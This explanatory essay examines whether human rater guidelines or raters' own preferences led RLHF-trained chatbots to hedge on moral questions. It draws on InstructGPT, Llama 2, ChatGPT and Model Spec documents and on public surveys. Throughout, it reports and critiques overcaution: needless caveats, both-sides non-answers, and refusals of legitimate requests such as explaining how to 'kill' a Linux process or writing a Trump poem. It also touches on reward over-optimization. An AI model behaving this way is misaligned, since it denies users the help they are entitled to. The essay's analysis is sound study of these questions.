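# Did human raters ask for hedged moral answers? Labeling guidelines compared with measured preferences

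## How human ratings can make a chatbot cautious about moral questions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's opinions of its answers. A developer pays people to compare answers, trains a second model to predict which answer they will choose, and adjusts the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and Meta used it for the chat version of Llama 2 in 2023.

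Chatbots that have gone through this training often hedge when someone asks them a moral question. Hedging here means weakening or withholding a judgment, for example by adding caveats, expressing doubt, summarizing both sides, referring the user to a professional, or declining to give an opinion. Developers may have requested it in the labeling guidelines, the written instructions that tell raters what counts as a better answer when they compare responses. Or the raters may simply prefer cautious answers. The training may also have amplified a small preference, or carried caution over from other kinds of requests.

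*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four inexpensive chatbots with the top-voted human advice on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships. On 153 of those posts, at least 70% of the substantial comments leaned toward leaving the partner, mostly because of controlling behavior, infidelity or threats to safety. The top comments on these posts scored 0.87 on an index of how far the wording favored leaving, while the chatbots scored between 0.34 and 0.57. Van Nuenen notes that Reddit voters reward bluntness, so the gap probably overstates the difference between chatbots and ordinary friends. The chatbots could also be more direct than they were by default, since asking them to write like a commenter on the forum closed about half of the gap in hedging. Van Nuenen treats safety training as one plausible cause, alongside the averaging of many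 sources in the training text and the general design of assistants. RLHF is therefore a possible cause, but confirming it would require evidence from the training process itself.

### One question, four answers

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a friend has been taking money from the till at the shop where they both work, and asks whether to report it. Here are four possible answers.

- A direct verdict: "Yes. Report it."
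- A verdict with one caveat: "Yes, report it, unless you might be wrong about what you saw."
- A both-sides answer: "Some people would put loyalty to a friend first, and others would put honesty toward an employer first. There are good reasons on each side."
- A refusal to give an opinion: "That is a personal decision and I can't tell you what is right. A counselor may be able to help."

Caveated answers, both-sides answers and refusals all count as hedging, but they give the person asking different things. A caveated answer gives advice and says when it would fail, as a careful friend might. A both-sides answer lists considerations but leaves out the weighing the person wanted. A refusal provides neither. A developer who asks raters to reward honesty about uncertainty has given them a reason to like caveats and hardly any reason to like refusals. A developer who worries about unqualified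 advice may have done the reverse.

These forms of caution don't always change together. When van Nuenen asked the chatbots to imitate the forum, they used fewer hedging words, but a different gap grew by 77% as their answers moved further toward sympathy and further from telling the person that they may act. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how often eight models abstained on dilemmas that mention someone's demographic identity. Six of them abstained in at most 0.4% of cases when the question was put plainly. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, abstained on 99.2% of the yes-or-no questions but only 12.4% of the questions that asked for a choice between two actions. The test required one of two options, so it could not measure caveats or both-sides answers, and a model that rarely refused may still hedge often.

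### From example answers to a trained chatbot

Training begins with a model that can only continue text. To make it answer questions, people write example answers and the developer trains the model to produce similar ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 27,540 examples for its model. If the contractors answer the question about the till by summarizing both sides, the model starts to do the same before raters have compared any answers.

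Raters next compared answers. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Meta's raters saw two answers, had to pick one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. These comparisons produce preference data, which record which answer the rater preferred. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that a choice alone leaves out the rater's reasons. A rater who picks the both-sides answer about the till may value its neutrality or its politeness, or may just like longer answers, and the data look the same in each case.

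In the third step the developer trains a reward model on these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry rule. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. If the both-sides answer about the till scores 1.4 and the direct verdict scores 1.0, the difference is 0.4 and a rater has a 60% chance of picking the both-sides answer. If the difference were 1.4, the chance would be 80%.

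Training sets the scores by minimizing a penalty, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If 60 of 100 raters choose the both-sides answer over the other one, and the reward model gives that choice probability p, the average penalty is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. A reward model that fits these raters perfectly therefore has a score difference of about 0.4, which faithfully encodes their mild preference. A reward model that put the probability at 80% would have an average penalty of 0.78, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each answer 50%.

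Real data have fewer labels per comparison than this. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the reward model has to infer a 60–40 split from single choices on many different questions. It does this poorly when the preference is slight. Meta's safety reward model agreed with raters on 94% of the safety comparisons they had marked "significantly better" and on 55% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta also changed the penalty so that strong preferences would produce larger score gaps, so its reward models' scores can't be converted directly into percentages of raters.

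The last step trains the chatbot itself, which researchers call the policy. The chatbot writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Raters don't see these answers. OpenAI added a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the example-answer stage. Meta at first used a simpler method, in which the model wrote several answers to each prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one. Both methods favor higher-scoring answers, so this step can make hedging more common than the raters' choices alone would suggest, an effect known as amplification.

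InstructGPT and Llama 2 are old models, though their developers described the raters' work in some detail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as only one part of the training that follows the initial training on internet text. A habit in a 2026 chatbot may have come from human raters or from a later stage that didn't use them.

### Four explanations of the hedging

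The simplest explanation is that developers asked for hedging and the reward model learned the raters' choices accurately. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there is no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved before it mentioned the pumpkin breaking. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such answers arose partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of what one knows. They did not test this, and their example was not about a moral question.

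If this account holds for moral questions too, the guidelines should contain a request that plausibly covers them, raters who follow the guidelines should choose the hedged answer about the till, and the reward model should favor that answer about as strongly as the raters do. Removing the request and collecting new comparisons should then reduce the hedging. A request for humility should also produce hedging mainly where there is real doubt, and van Nuenen's results fit that prediction badly. On 891 posts that all four chatbots had classified as involving harm, their advice contained nine times as much hedging language as the human comments. This evidence is suggestive at most, because forum members agree most readily when a story fits a familiar script, and a stranger who has heard only one side may have good reason for doubt.

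A second possibility is that raters only slightly preferred hedging and the reward model exaggerated the preference. In the example, 60 of 100 raters choose the both-sides answer, but the reward model scores the answers as if 80 had. This could happen if hedged answers tend to be longer or more polite and the reward model attributes some of the appeal of length and politeness to hedging. Lambert lists hedging among the common signs of over-optimization in early chat models, which means training a chatbot too hard to maximize an imperfect score. He calls it an open question whether the error comes from the reward model's fit to the preferences or from the later training of the chatbot.

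If the reward model exaggerates the raters' preference for hedging, it should pick the hedged answer more often, or by a wider margin, than the raters did on the same pairs of answers. A chatbot that hedges more than its raters wanted is not enough to show this, because amplification would produce the same chatbot from a faithful reward model. Buyl and colleagues give some reason to look at amplification, the later step. In their tests on safety data, reward models could closely match how people ranked competing principles, but RLHF did not reliably carry that ranking over to the chatbot.

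The guidelines may also have said too little, and raters may have filled the gap with their own caution. An underspecified instruction names a goal, such as "harmless", and leaves raters to work out what it requires in each case. When judging whether it is harmful to tell someone to report a friend, one rater might think of the friend losing a job, another might think of the shop owner, and a third might decide that it is safest to take no position. Buyl and colleagues call this latitude alignment discretion and compare it to the discretion of judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. In their example, a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate asks for health advice, and the best answer depends on whether the rater puts accuracy, referral to experts or calming anxiety first.

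In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI report that some raters, when ranking answers to users who had mentioned self-harm, favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. They warn that vague instructions leave raters to rely on their personal biases and can make a model overly cautious or judgmental. If this explains hedged moral answers, the guidelines should be silent or ambiguous about moral verdicts, and raters should disagree more on moral questions than on questions the guidelines settle. A different group of raters with the same instructions should also produce a different amount of hedging, and more precise instructions should narrow these differences. General disagreement among raters is only weak support, because people also disagree about things unrelated to morality, such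 as poems. Across all kinds of task, OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The remaining explanation is that hedging spread to moral questions from safety training, without anyone choosing it. Developers train chatbots to turn down dangerous requests, and a question about a friend's theft shares words with a request for help with stealing. The training could also cover requests that were merely rude. In one of Meta's example answers, a person responded to a prompt for a brutal roast with swearing by declining and recommending constructive feedback. Touvron and colleagues observed that Llama 2 generalized quickly from a few thousand safe examples, and that its safe answers were often more detailed than those the average contractor wrote. They also had the model answer adversarial prompts with an added line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", then trained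 it on those answers with the line removed. This sometimes produced vague replies full of generic concerns.

If caution spreads from safety training to moral questions, it should produce patterns that the other accounts do not predict. Hedging should depend on surface wording, so that "my friend stole from the till" draws more of it than an equally hard dilemma about a broken promise. Hedging should also increase with the share of safety data in training, and some should appear after training on example answers, before a reward model is used. Raters who compare answers to the question about the till might even prefer the direct verdict. The best-known related effect is false refusal, in which a chatbot declines a legitimate request because it looks unsafe. Lambert gives the example of an early chat model that would not explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer because harming living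 beings is wrong. He adds that such refusals have become less prominent over time, and that blaming RLHF alone is inaccurate because the developer's data guidelines and the deployed chatbot's standing instructions also shaped them.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same chatbot. For example, a vague guideline may leave room for raters' mild preference for caution, which a reward model then amplifies. Any of the four could explain a hedged answer from the finished chatbot, so counting hedges in its answers cannot distinguish between them. To do that, researchers need the guidelines, the raters' choices and the reward model's scores, preferably for the same questions.

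### Whose intention?

Whether the hedging was intended depends on whose intention is meant. There are at least three possibilities: what the developer wanted, what a reasonable reader would take the written guidelines to require, and what the rater was trying to reward. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT reflects their own preferences as researchers as well as those of its raters, because the researchers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the model through the prompts they sent.

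The developer deliberately told raters to reward epistemic humility, so a rater who preferred a hedged answer, as in the pumpkin example, could fairly claim to be following instructions. Yet Ouyang and colleagues list such answers among the model's "simple mistakes". If they are right to suspect that the instruction contributed to the hedging, the raters did roughly what they were told and the developer got answers it did not want.

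## What OpenAI told its raters

Ouyang and colleagues printed only excerpts of their instructions to InstructGPT's raters in the supplement to their paper, because the full instructions were very long. OpenAI put a longer document online, which it describes in the project's public repository as the instructions for "final evaluations", in which raters scored finished models. Raters worked under different priorities when they compared answers for training, and Ouyang and colleagues describe those priorities in only a few sentences. The evaluation instructions are still the best place to start, since they show in detail how OpenAI explained its goals to raters.

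### Helpful, truthful and harmless

OpenAI asked raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It uses clear language, addresses the question the user meant to ask, and doesn't ramble or repeat what the user wrote. A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless answer doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment, or institutions that people depend on. OpenAI's examples of harmless behavior include treating people with kindness and respect, and "not giving bad real-world advice".

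These instructions don't address moral questions as such, though the warning about bad advice comes close. Telling someone to report a friend for taking money from the till is real-world advice, and it could turn out badly. But a rater who thinks reporting is right has no reason to mark down an answer that directly recommends it, since OpenAI warned only against bad advice. A rater who isn't sure might consider any firm recommendation risky.

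Other passages discourage hedging. OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" She never did, and OpenAI told raters that "It's not totally clear" is the wrong answer. The model should say that the premise is false. InstructGPT's answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin would do badly by this standard and by the rule against rambling. But the Clinton example concerns a fact, so it doesn't help raters with questions where people agree on the facts and disagree about what to do.

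### When the goals conflict

For most tasks, OpenAI told its evaluation raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They were to prefer a more helpful answer over a safer one only if three conditions held:

- it was much more helpful than the alternative
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task did not seem to belong to a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice

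Suppose a rater applies this to the question about the till and compares "Yes. Report it." with the both-sides answer. The verdict is plausibly much more helpful, since the both-sides answer leaves the question open. The rater might consider it slightly or seriously less harmless, depending on whether they imagine it leading to an awkward conversation or a criminal charge. The condition about high stakes is the hardest to apply, because a question about theft at work is close to legal advice, a question about a troubled friendship is close to therapy, and OpenAI's list of domains ended in "etc." If the rater decides that the stakes are high, the exception no longer applies and the rater should prefer the safer answer, however useful the verdict is.

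The rule favors the both-sides answer only if the rater believes that answer is safer. OpenAI's definition of harm included loss of property, and a person who gets no advice may say nothing while the shop keeps losing money. Two raters could therefore follow the rule carefully and still disagree about which answer is safer.

OpenAI suggested that raters decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. Ouyang and colleagues also had raters record whether each answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant. People in that job rarely tell customers whether to report their friends, so a rater who took the comparison literally might have expected a polite, somewhat detached answer. OpenAI ended by acknowledging that the trade-offs were hard and telling raters to use their best judgment, which left most of the decision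 on moral questions to them.

### The training raters had different priorities

Ouyang and colleagues report that raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled the training data. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Those evaluations measured the models after training, so the evaluation rule doesn't explain the model's caution.

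The published priority rule therefore can't explain why the InstructGPT reward model favored hedging, if it did. Some of the other wording may have been the same in both versions of the instructions. OpenAI revised them throughout the project, partly to fix passages that raters found confusing, but has not said which sentences changed.

Putting helpfulness first should have worked against hedging, and especially against refusals, because someone who asks whether to report a friend usually wants an answer. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the finished model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed the user's instructions even when doing so could cause harm, which fits this priority well. It is harder to explain why the same raters, working under the same priority, also helped produce a model that was too reluctant to commit itself on simple questions.

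OpenAI was already exploring ways to sometimes prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead when training later models, particularly by having them refuse certain requests. It warned that such models might overgeneralize and refuse innocuous requests.

### The request for epistemic humility

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that a separate instruction, to reward epistemic humility, had encouraged the hedging. The published excerpt contains neither that phrase nor any general request to express doubt. In the closest passage, OpenAI warns against misleading information and "information with questionable authenticity", but illustrates the warning with the Clinton example, in which expressing doubt is the mistake. The request for humility may have been in the training instructions, in a part of the document outside the excerpt, or in the researchers' replies to raters' questions.

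The missing wording matters because raters could read the phrase in different ways. One rater might reward answers that admit doubt when the model is likely to be wrong, which is sensible and would not favor the pumpkin answer. Another might reward answers that sound modest, which would favor it. If raters rewarded modest-sounding answers, either OpenAI's wording invited that reading or OpenAI wanted the first and underspecified its instruction.

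The researchers proposed adversarial data collection rather than a change to the instruction. People would look for questions that the model handled badly, and developers would add them to the training data. The researchers believed this could dramatically reduce the hedging. On this view, raters had seen too few simple questions with needlessly hedged answers. Ouyang and colleagues objected only to the model offering several possible answers when the context made one fairly clear, which would not be true of many moral dilemmas.

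### Raters chosen for their sensitivity

Raters' own caution may also have contributed. OpenAI had selected them partly for something similar to caution, the ability to recognize and respond carefully to sensitive text. The researchers labeled a set of prompts and answers as sensitive or not, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Sensitive text was anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, political or "judgemental" text. Candidates also ranked several answers by quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. Finally, OpenAI asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

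The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and an average grade of 6 for the written replies. OpenAI made the final choice subjectively.

The inclusion of judgmental text is relevant because telling someone to report a friend implies a judgment about the friend. People who are quick to notice such judgments may like them less than most people do, although a rater could flag an answer as sensitive without ranking it low. The screening also makes it harder to separate the raters' preferences from those of OpenAI's researchers, because OpenAI hired people partly for ranking answers as its researchers did.

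OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73%. If the screening had selected raters who were unusually fond of caution, the second group might have liked InstructGPT less. But this is a weak test of attitudes to hedging, because it covered all kinds of tasks and raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. A disagreement about caveats could easily have had no visible effect on the overall result.

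### How few moral questions raters saw

Requests for a moral judgment made up 1.1% of the prompts used to train the reward model, or about 365 of 33,207 if the share held throughout. This count is an estimate because OpenAI changed its categories during the project and did not label every prompt for every category. Among the prompts for which contractors wrote example answers, the share was 0.3%, or about 38 of 12,725. Requests for opinionated content were more common, at 7.7% of the reward model's prompts, or roughly 2,560.

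With six to 36 pairs from each ranking, 365 prompts would yield about 2,200 to 13,100 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt mostly record one person's reaction to one question, so they provide less information than the same number of independent pairs would. Many would also compare two hedged answers, or a good answer with a garbled one.

If a fifth of the 365 prompts each produced one useful comparison between a hedged answer and a direct one, there would be 73 comparisons. If raters preferred the hedged answer 60% of the time, the standard error of the observed share would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 73), or about 5.7 percentage points, and the observed share would fall between 49% and 71% about 95% of the time. A researcher with these 73 choices could hardly tell a mild preference from none, and the reward model would have been trained on no better evidence about moral questions.

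Most of what the reward model learned about hedging must therefore have come from other kinds of request. If raters rewarded modest answers to questions about history or health, the reward model could have applied the same standard to the question about the friend and the till. A general instruction about humility is thus a more likely influence than anything OpenAI said about morality, and InstructGPT could have learned to hedge on moral questions even if its raters did not prefer hedged moral answers.

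The small number does not rule out a direct influence. A reward model starts as a language model that can already recognize a moral question, and may need only a few examples to learn how raters want such questions answered.

### ChatGPT and controversial topics

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its guidelines for the model did explicitly ask raters for neutrality. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that the company gives raters, whom it calls reviewers, both specific and general guidance. The general guidance includes "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI published part of the guidelines, dated July 2022, with the post. Kopytoff's *‘I can’t answer that’* (2023) reports that OpenAI updated the guidelines in December 2022, after seeing how the public used ChatGPT.

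The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces the main list of OpenAI's guidelines for raters. When a user raises a controversial topic, the chatbot should offer to describe the viewpoints of some people and movements. It should split politically loaded questions into simpler factual ones where it can, and it should not take a side or judge one group as good or bad. A rater who chose a both-sides answer to a question about abortion was therefore following OpenAI's instructions.

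The request less clearly covers personal moral advice. The section concerns "culture war" topics, and Kopytoff lists abortion, homosexuality, transgender rights, and cultural conflicts over "values, morality, and lifestyle". A cautious rater could read "morality" to include personal advice. But these are disputes between large groups of people, and there is no such dispute over taking money from tills. Telling someone to report a friend doesn't affiliate the chatbot with a party or judge a group.

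The rule could still have affected answers to personal questions. OpenAI says it can't write detailed instructions for every input, so it outlines a few categories and relies on the model to generalize from the reviewers' ratings. Reviewers might have treated any question on which people disagree as "controversial". Even if none did, the model might not have learned to distinguish political controversy from ordinary moral advice. Reviewers could raise doubtful cases at weekly meetings with OpenAI, which might have limited their own misreadings but would have done little about the model's.

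The guidelines also limited hedging. If someone asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, OpenAI wanted the chatbot to provide one "without qualifiers". It made an exception for ideas and crimes that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide and slavery. The chatbot could report the arguments that historical movements had made for them, but it should not argue for them itself.

Some early complaints about ChatGPT were about answers that were direct rather than evasive. The Verge mentions a case in which the chatbot gave the strange verdict that using a racial slur is never morally permissible, even to disarm a nuclear bomb. Training a chatbot to be cautious about offensive language can evidently make its moral answers either more or less categorical.

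In another case, ChatGPT was more cautious than the written rules required. It refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes but wrote one about Joe Biden. Albergotti (2023), in *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump*, reports that OpenAI's researchers had noticed a category of refusals "that should have been answers". According to his sources at the company, OpenAI had never made a rule or designed any training to avoid the subject of Trump. Albergotti suggests that raters marked down incendiary answers, and that the model associated Trump's name with the angry text that surrounds it online. This is a guess, but it describes how a model could become cautious about a topic without anyone asking for it.

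### Moral questions in the Model Spec

In May 2024 OpenAI published the first version of the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The company based it partly on earlier documentation for raters and intended it to guide people who label data (OpenAI, 2024). It preferred to handle controversial topics with default behaviors that developers and users could change, rather than with fixed rules.

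In the February 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks for a both-sides answer to "moral or ethical questions" in general, although its example is a dispute about the law. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". OpenAI acknowledged that the principle may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral on things that some people consider wrong.

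OpenAI wanted the model to answer plainly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. For example, the model should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. In another example, similar to the earlier complaint about the slur, a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. OpenAI marked "Yes" as correct and treated both "No" and a speech about the complexity of the question as violations.

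Most of the questions people bring to a chatbot are less clear-cut than slavery and less contested than euthanasia, and OpenAI's examples call for a balanced answer to some of them and a direct answer to others. If a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the model should give the advantages of each, and an answer that favors adoption fails for being too moralistic. If a user asks whether it is all right to enjoy reading erotica with their wife, the model should say that it is perfectly okay, and a hedged answer that invites the user to consider whether the habit fits their values is a violation. OpenAI seems to have been willing to reassure users directly about harmless private choices but much less willing to tell them that one acceptable choice was morally better than another.

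The question about the till asks both whether the theft was wrong and whether to report a friend, and these rules treat the two differently. Few people would defend the theft, so the model should be able to say plainly that it was wrong. Decent people disagree about whether to report a friend, so a rater who followed the February text could reasonably prefer an answer that left that decision open, though being vague about the theft as well would be false neutrality.

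OpenAI also set out when doubt is worth expressing. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Let g be what the model gains by being confident when it is right, and l what it loses by being confident when it is wrong. If it has a probability p of being right, it should be confident when

p × g > (1 − p) × l, or p > l / (g + l)

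OpenAI ranked outcomes such as confident errors and needless hedging but didn't say how much worse one was than another, so the ranking doesn't set a threshold for hedging. If a confident error were three times as bad as needless hedging, for example, the model should hedge when it is less than 75% sure. The ranking is still more precise than a general request for humility, because it favors hedging only when the model might be wrong. It doesn't transfer easily to moral questions, where raters may have no agreed answer to check against. For opinions, OpenAI's advice was to present them as subjective instead of expressing uncertainty.

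Users could override the neutral default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frustrated user doesn't want to hear both sides, and the model agrees to stop presenting them. OpenAI also admitted that its released models did not yet fully follow the Spec. The February text appeared three years after InstructGPT, so it may help explain why later chatbots hedge, but it can't have started the practice.

### Personal advice

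OpenAI's reasons for caution about personal decisions have little to do with political neutrality. In the October version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to provide information on legal, medical and financial matters without giving definitive advice that a licensed professional should give, and to add a short disclaimer or suggest that the user see a professional.

The examples show that OpenAI wanted cautious answers that still inform the user. When a user asks whether to buy a particular stock, the approved answer declines to give direct advice but says that broad index funds suit most people better than individual stocks. It also offers to set out the case for and against the company. An answer that only explains why the model can't advise is a violation. If someone gets dizzy when standing up, a flat diagnosis is also a violation. The model should name the likely cause, mention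 others, and say when to see a doctor.

In another example, a user who is no longer sure they like their partner asks whether to break up. The approved answer begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". OpenAI explains that the model should help people find their own way and should not make decisions for them. This is a written request to withhold a verdict on a personal question. A rater might well apply it to the answer that calls the till a personal decision, although a theft affects the shop owner in a way that a breakup does not affect a partner.

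The breakup example resembles the reluctance that van Nuenen found in chatbots asked about relationships. But the user in OpenAI's example mentions only fading affection, not infidelity or threats. Respect for a person's independence is a weaker reason to stay silent when someone else is threatening that independence.

OpenAI reorganized the Spec again in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That value could support either kind of answer about the till, because people can still choose freely after hearing a frank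 opinion, and some would choose better for it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the previous one, so a reversal on moral questions would be surprising. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. InstructGPT's raters had a similar problem in 2022, because OpenAI told them how to handle a false claim about Hillary Clinton but left them to decide how to handle a question about a friend who steals from an employer.

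## What people say they want from an AI asked a moral question

When OpenAI told its raters to favor neutrality on controversial topics, it may have been asking for what the public wanted. People who take part in surveys and consultations about chatbots often say they want balance, which can mean at least two things. They may want a chatbot to consider both sides before giving its view, or they may want it to give no view at all. Only people who mean the second are asking for hedged moral answers.

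### Who asks chatbots for moral advice

*Americans and AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly one in four use them daily. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. According to The Next Web (2026), 10% used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Some of those conversations probably include moral questions, but the figures don't show how many.

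For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues asked 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" Respondents answered on a seven-point scale from "never" to "once a day or more". People who prayed and attended religious services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people sought this advice.

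Most of the link between religious practice and asking chatbots for moral advice came from a general habit of seeking such advice. Religious participants also turned to other sources more often, even when the researchers left out explicitly religious ones. These people seem to use chatbots as one source of advice among several, so they might have less need for a verdict, or they might want another frank opinion to compare with the rest. Zheng and colleagues asked how often people sought advice and how interested they were in it, but not what kind of answer they wanted. They also asked whether people thought moral questions had objectively right answers, but this belief did not help predict how often people consulted chatbots once the researchers had allowed for religious practice.

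### Principles chosen by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, invited members of the American public to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults took part. The sample was roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, but it included only people who had already read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The request they received was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements, and could add their own. The researchers then removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275 statements.

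To choose among them, the researchers used software that divided participants into two groups with different voting patterns. They then gave each statement a score:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

The cutoff was about 0.72, so a statement passed if 85% of each group agreed with it. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 70% of the other would score 0.67 and fail. The rule keeps the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also favors statements that hardly anyone could object to, such as that a chatbot should be fair. A statement about what the chatbot should say to someone with a dishonest friend would probably divide people.

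Several of the 75 resulting principles do call for balance or doubt. One favors the answer that "reflects all sides of a situation", and another the answer that best acknowledges that more than one answer can be correct. Others favor facts over opinion, or a chatbot that presents itself as not having definite answers. Someone using these principles to compare answers to the question about the till would have good reason to pick the both-sides answer. But the list also calls for clear and concise answers, for as much help as possible, and for answers that don't condone violence or endorse cruelty. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants which principle should take priority when two conflict.

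The principle about all sides was originally more about politics than its final wording suggests. The researchers made it by merging three statements from participants. One was a request for all sides of "a question or political disagreement", another was a request for both sides of the political spectrum, and only the third referred to situations in general. The merged principle doesn't mention politics, so it applies equally to an election and a friend's theft.

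Too few participants agreed with the statement "AI should not give advice" for it to make the public's list of principles. Anthropic's own 58 principles were in some ways more restrictive. They favored answers that did not imply that the chatbot had opinions or offer medical advice. The public's list had no close match for the principle about medical advice.

The researchers then trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model does part of the raters' work by comparing answers against written principles. On questions from opinion polls, the model trained on the public's principles seems to have declined more often to give political opinions, but it was more direct about some moral questions. When asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, it answered yes, absolutely, while the model trained on Anthropic's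 principles replied that it did not feel comfortable giving advice about animal cruelty. When asked whether to legalize murder, the publicly trained model explained why killing people is wrong, and the other model changed the subject.

In one example, a user complained about a shopper who had taken twenty items to the express checkout. Both models declined to criticize the shopper, and the publicly trained one suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt. The researchers wrote their prompts to bring out differences between the models, so their examples can't show how often either model hedged. Raters also talked to both models and chose the answers they preferred, and their choices showed no clear difference in helpfulness.

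Participants voted without seeing any chatbot answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing examples in future. Someone who voted for "all sides of a situation" might have been surprised if the chatbot then argued both sides when asked about a thief.

### Neutral answers about politics

The best evidence that people like hedged answers comes from politics. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied whether Americans thought chatbots' answers were politically slanted. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views.

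*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance and showed people the answers. People found the neutral answers less biased and higher in quality, and were more likely to trust them. They also said they would be more likely to consider using the model, though this increase was modest among Republicans. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides", so they were more hedged.

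One of the topics was the death penalty, which is both a moral and a political question. People saw an Alibaba model's answer, which favored abolition, as leaning left. A Google model's neutral answer included strong arguments on both sides and a note that there was no consensus. People who preferred such an answer may have thought that a chatbot shouldn't judge moral questions, or they may have disliked a product that seemed to favor the other party. Advice about the till would not seem partisan. The study therefore gives good reason to expect people to welcome both-sides answers on moral questions that divide the parties, but much less reason to expect the same on private ones.

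Hall's Free Systems essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round of the research on models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers perceived as unslanted. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the neutral instruction, because participants rated both slant and quality and may have marked an answer down on both if they disliked it for some other reason. An answer can also seem unslanted and still reach a conclusion, so people who prefer unslanted answers may not prefer hedged ones.

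Hall does not want chatbots to be neutral about everything. He recommends neutrality where the evidence is mixed or the question depends on competing values. As an example of neutrality going wrong, he cites Google's Gemini, which was asked in 2024 whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society and replied that this was for each individual to decide. In Harrison's article, Hall says that some matters of principle may have to outweigh people's perceptions of slant.

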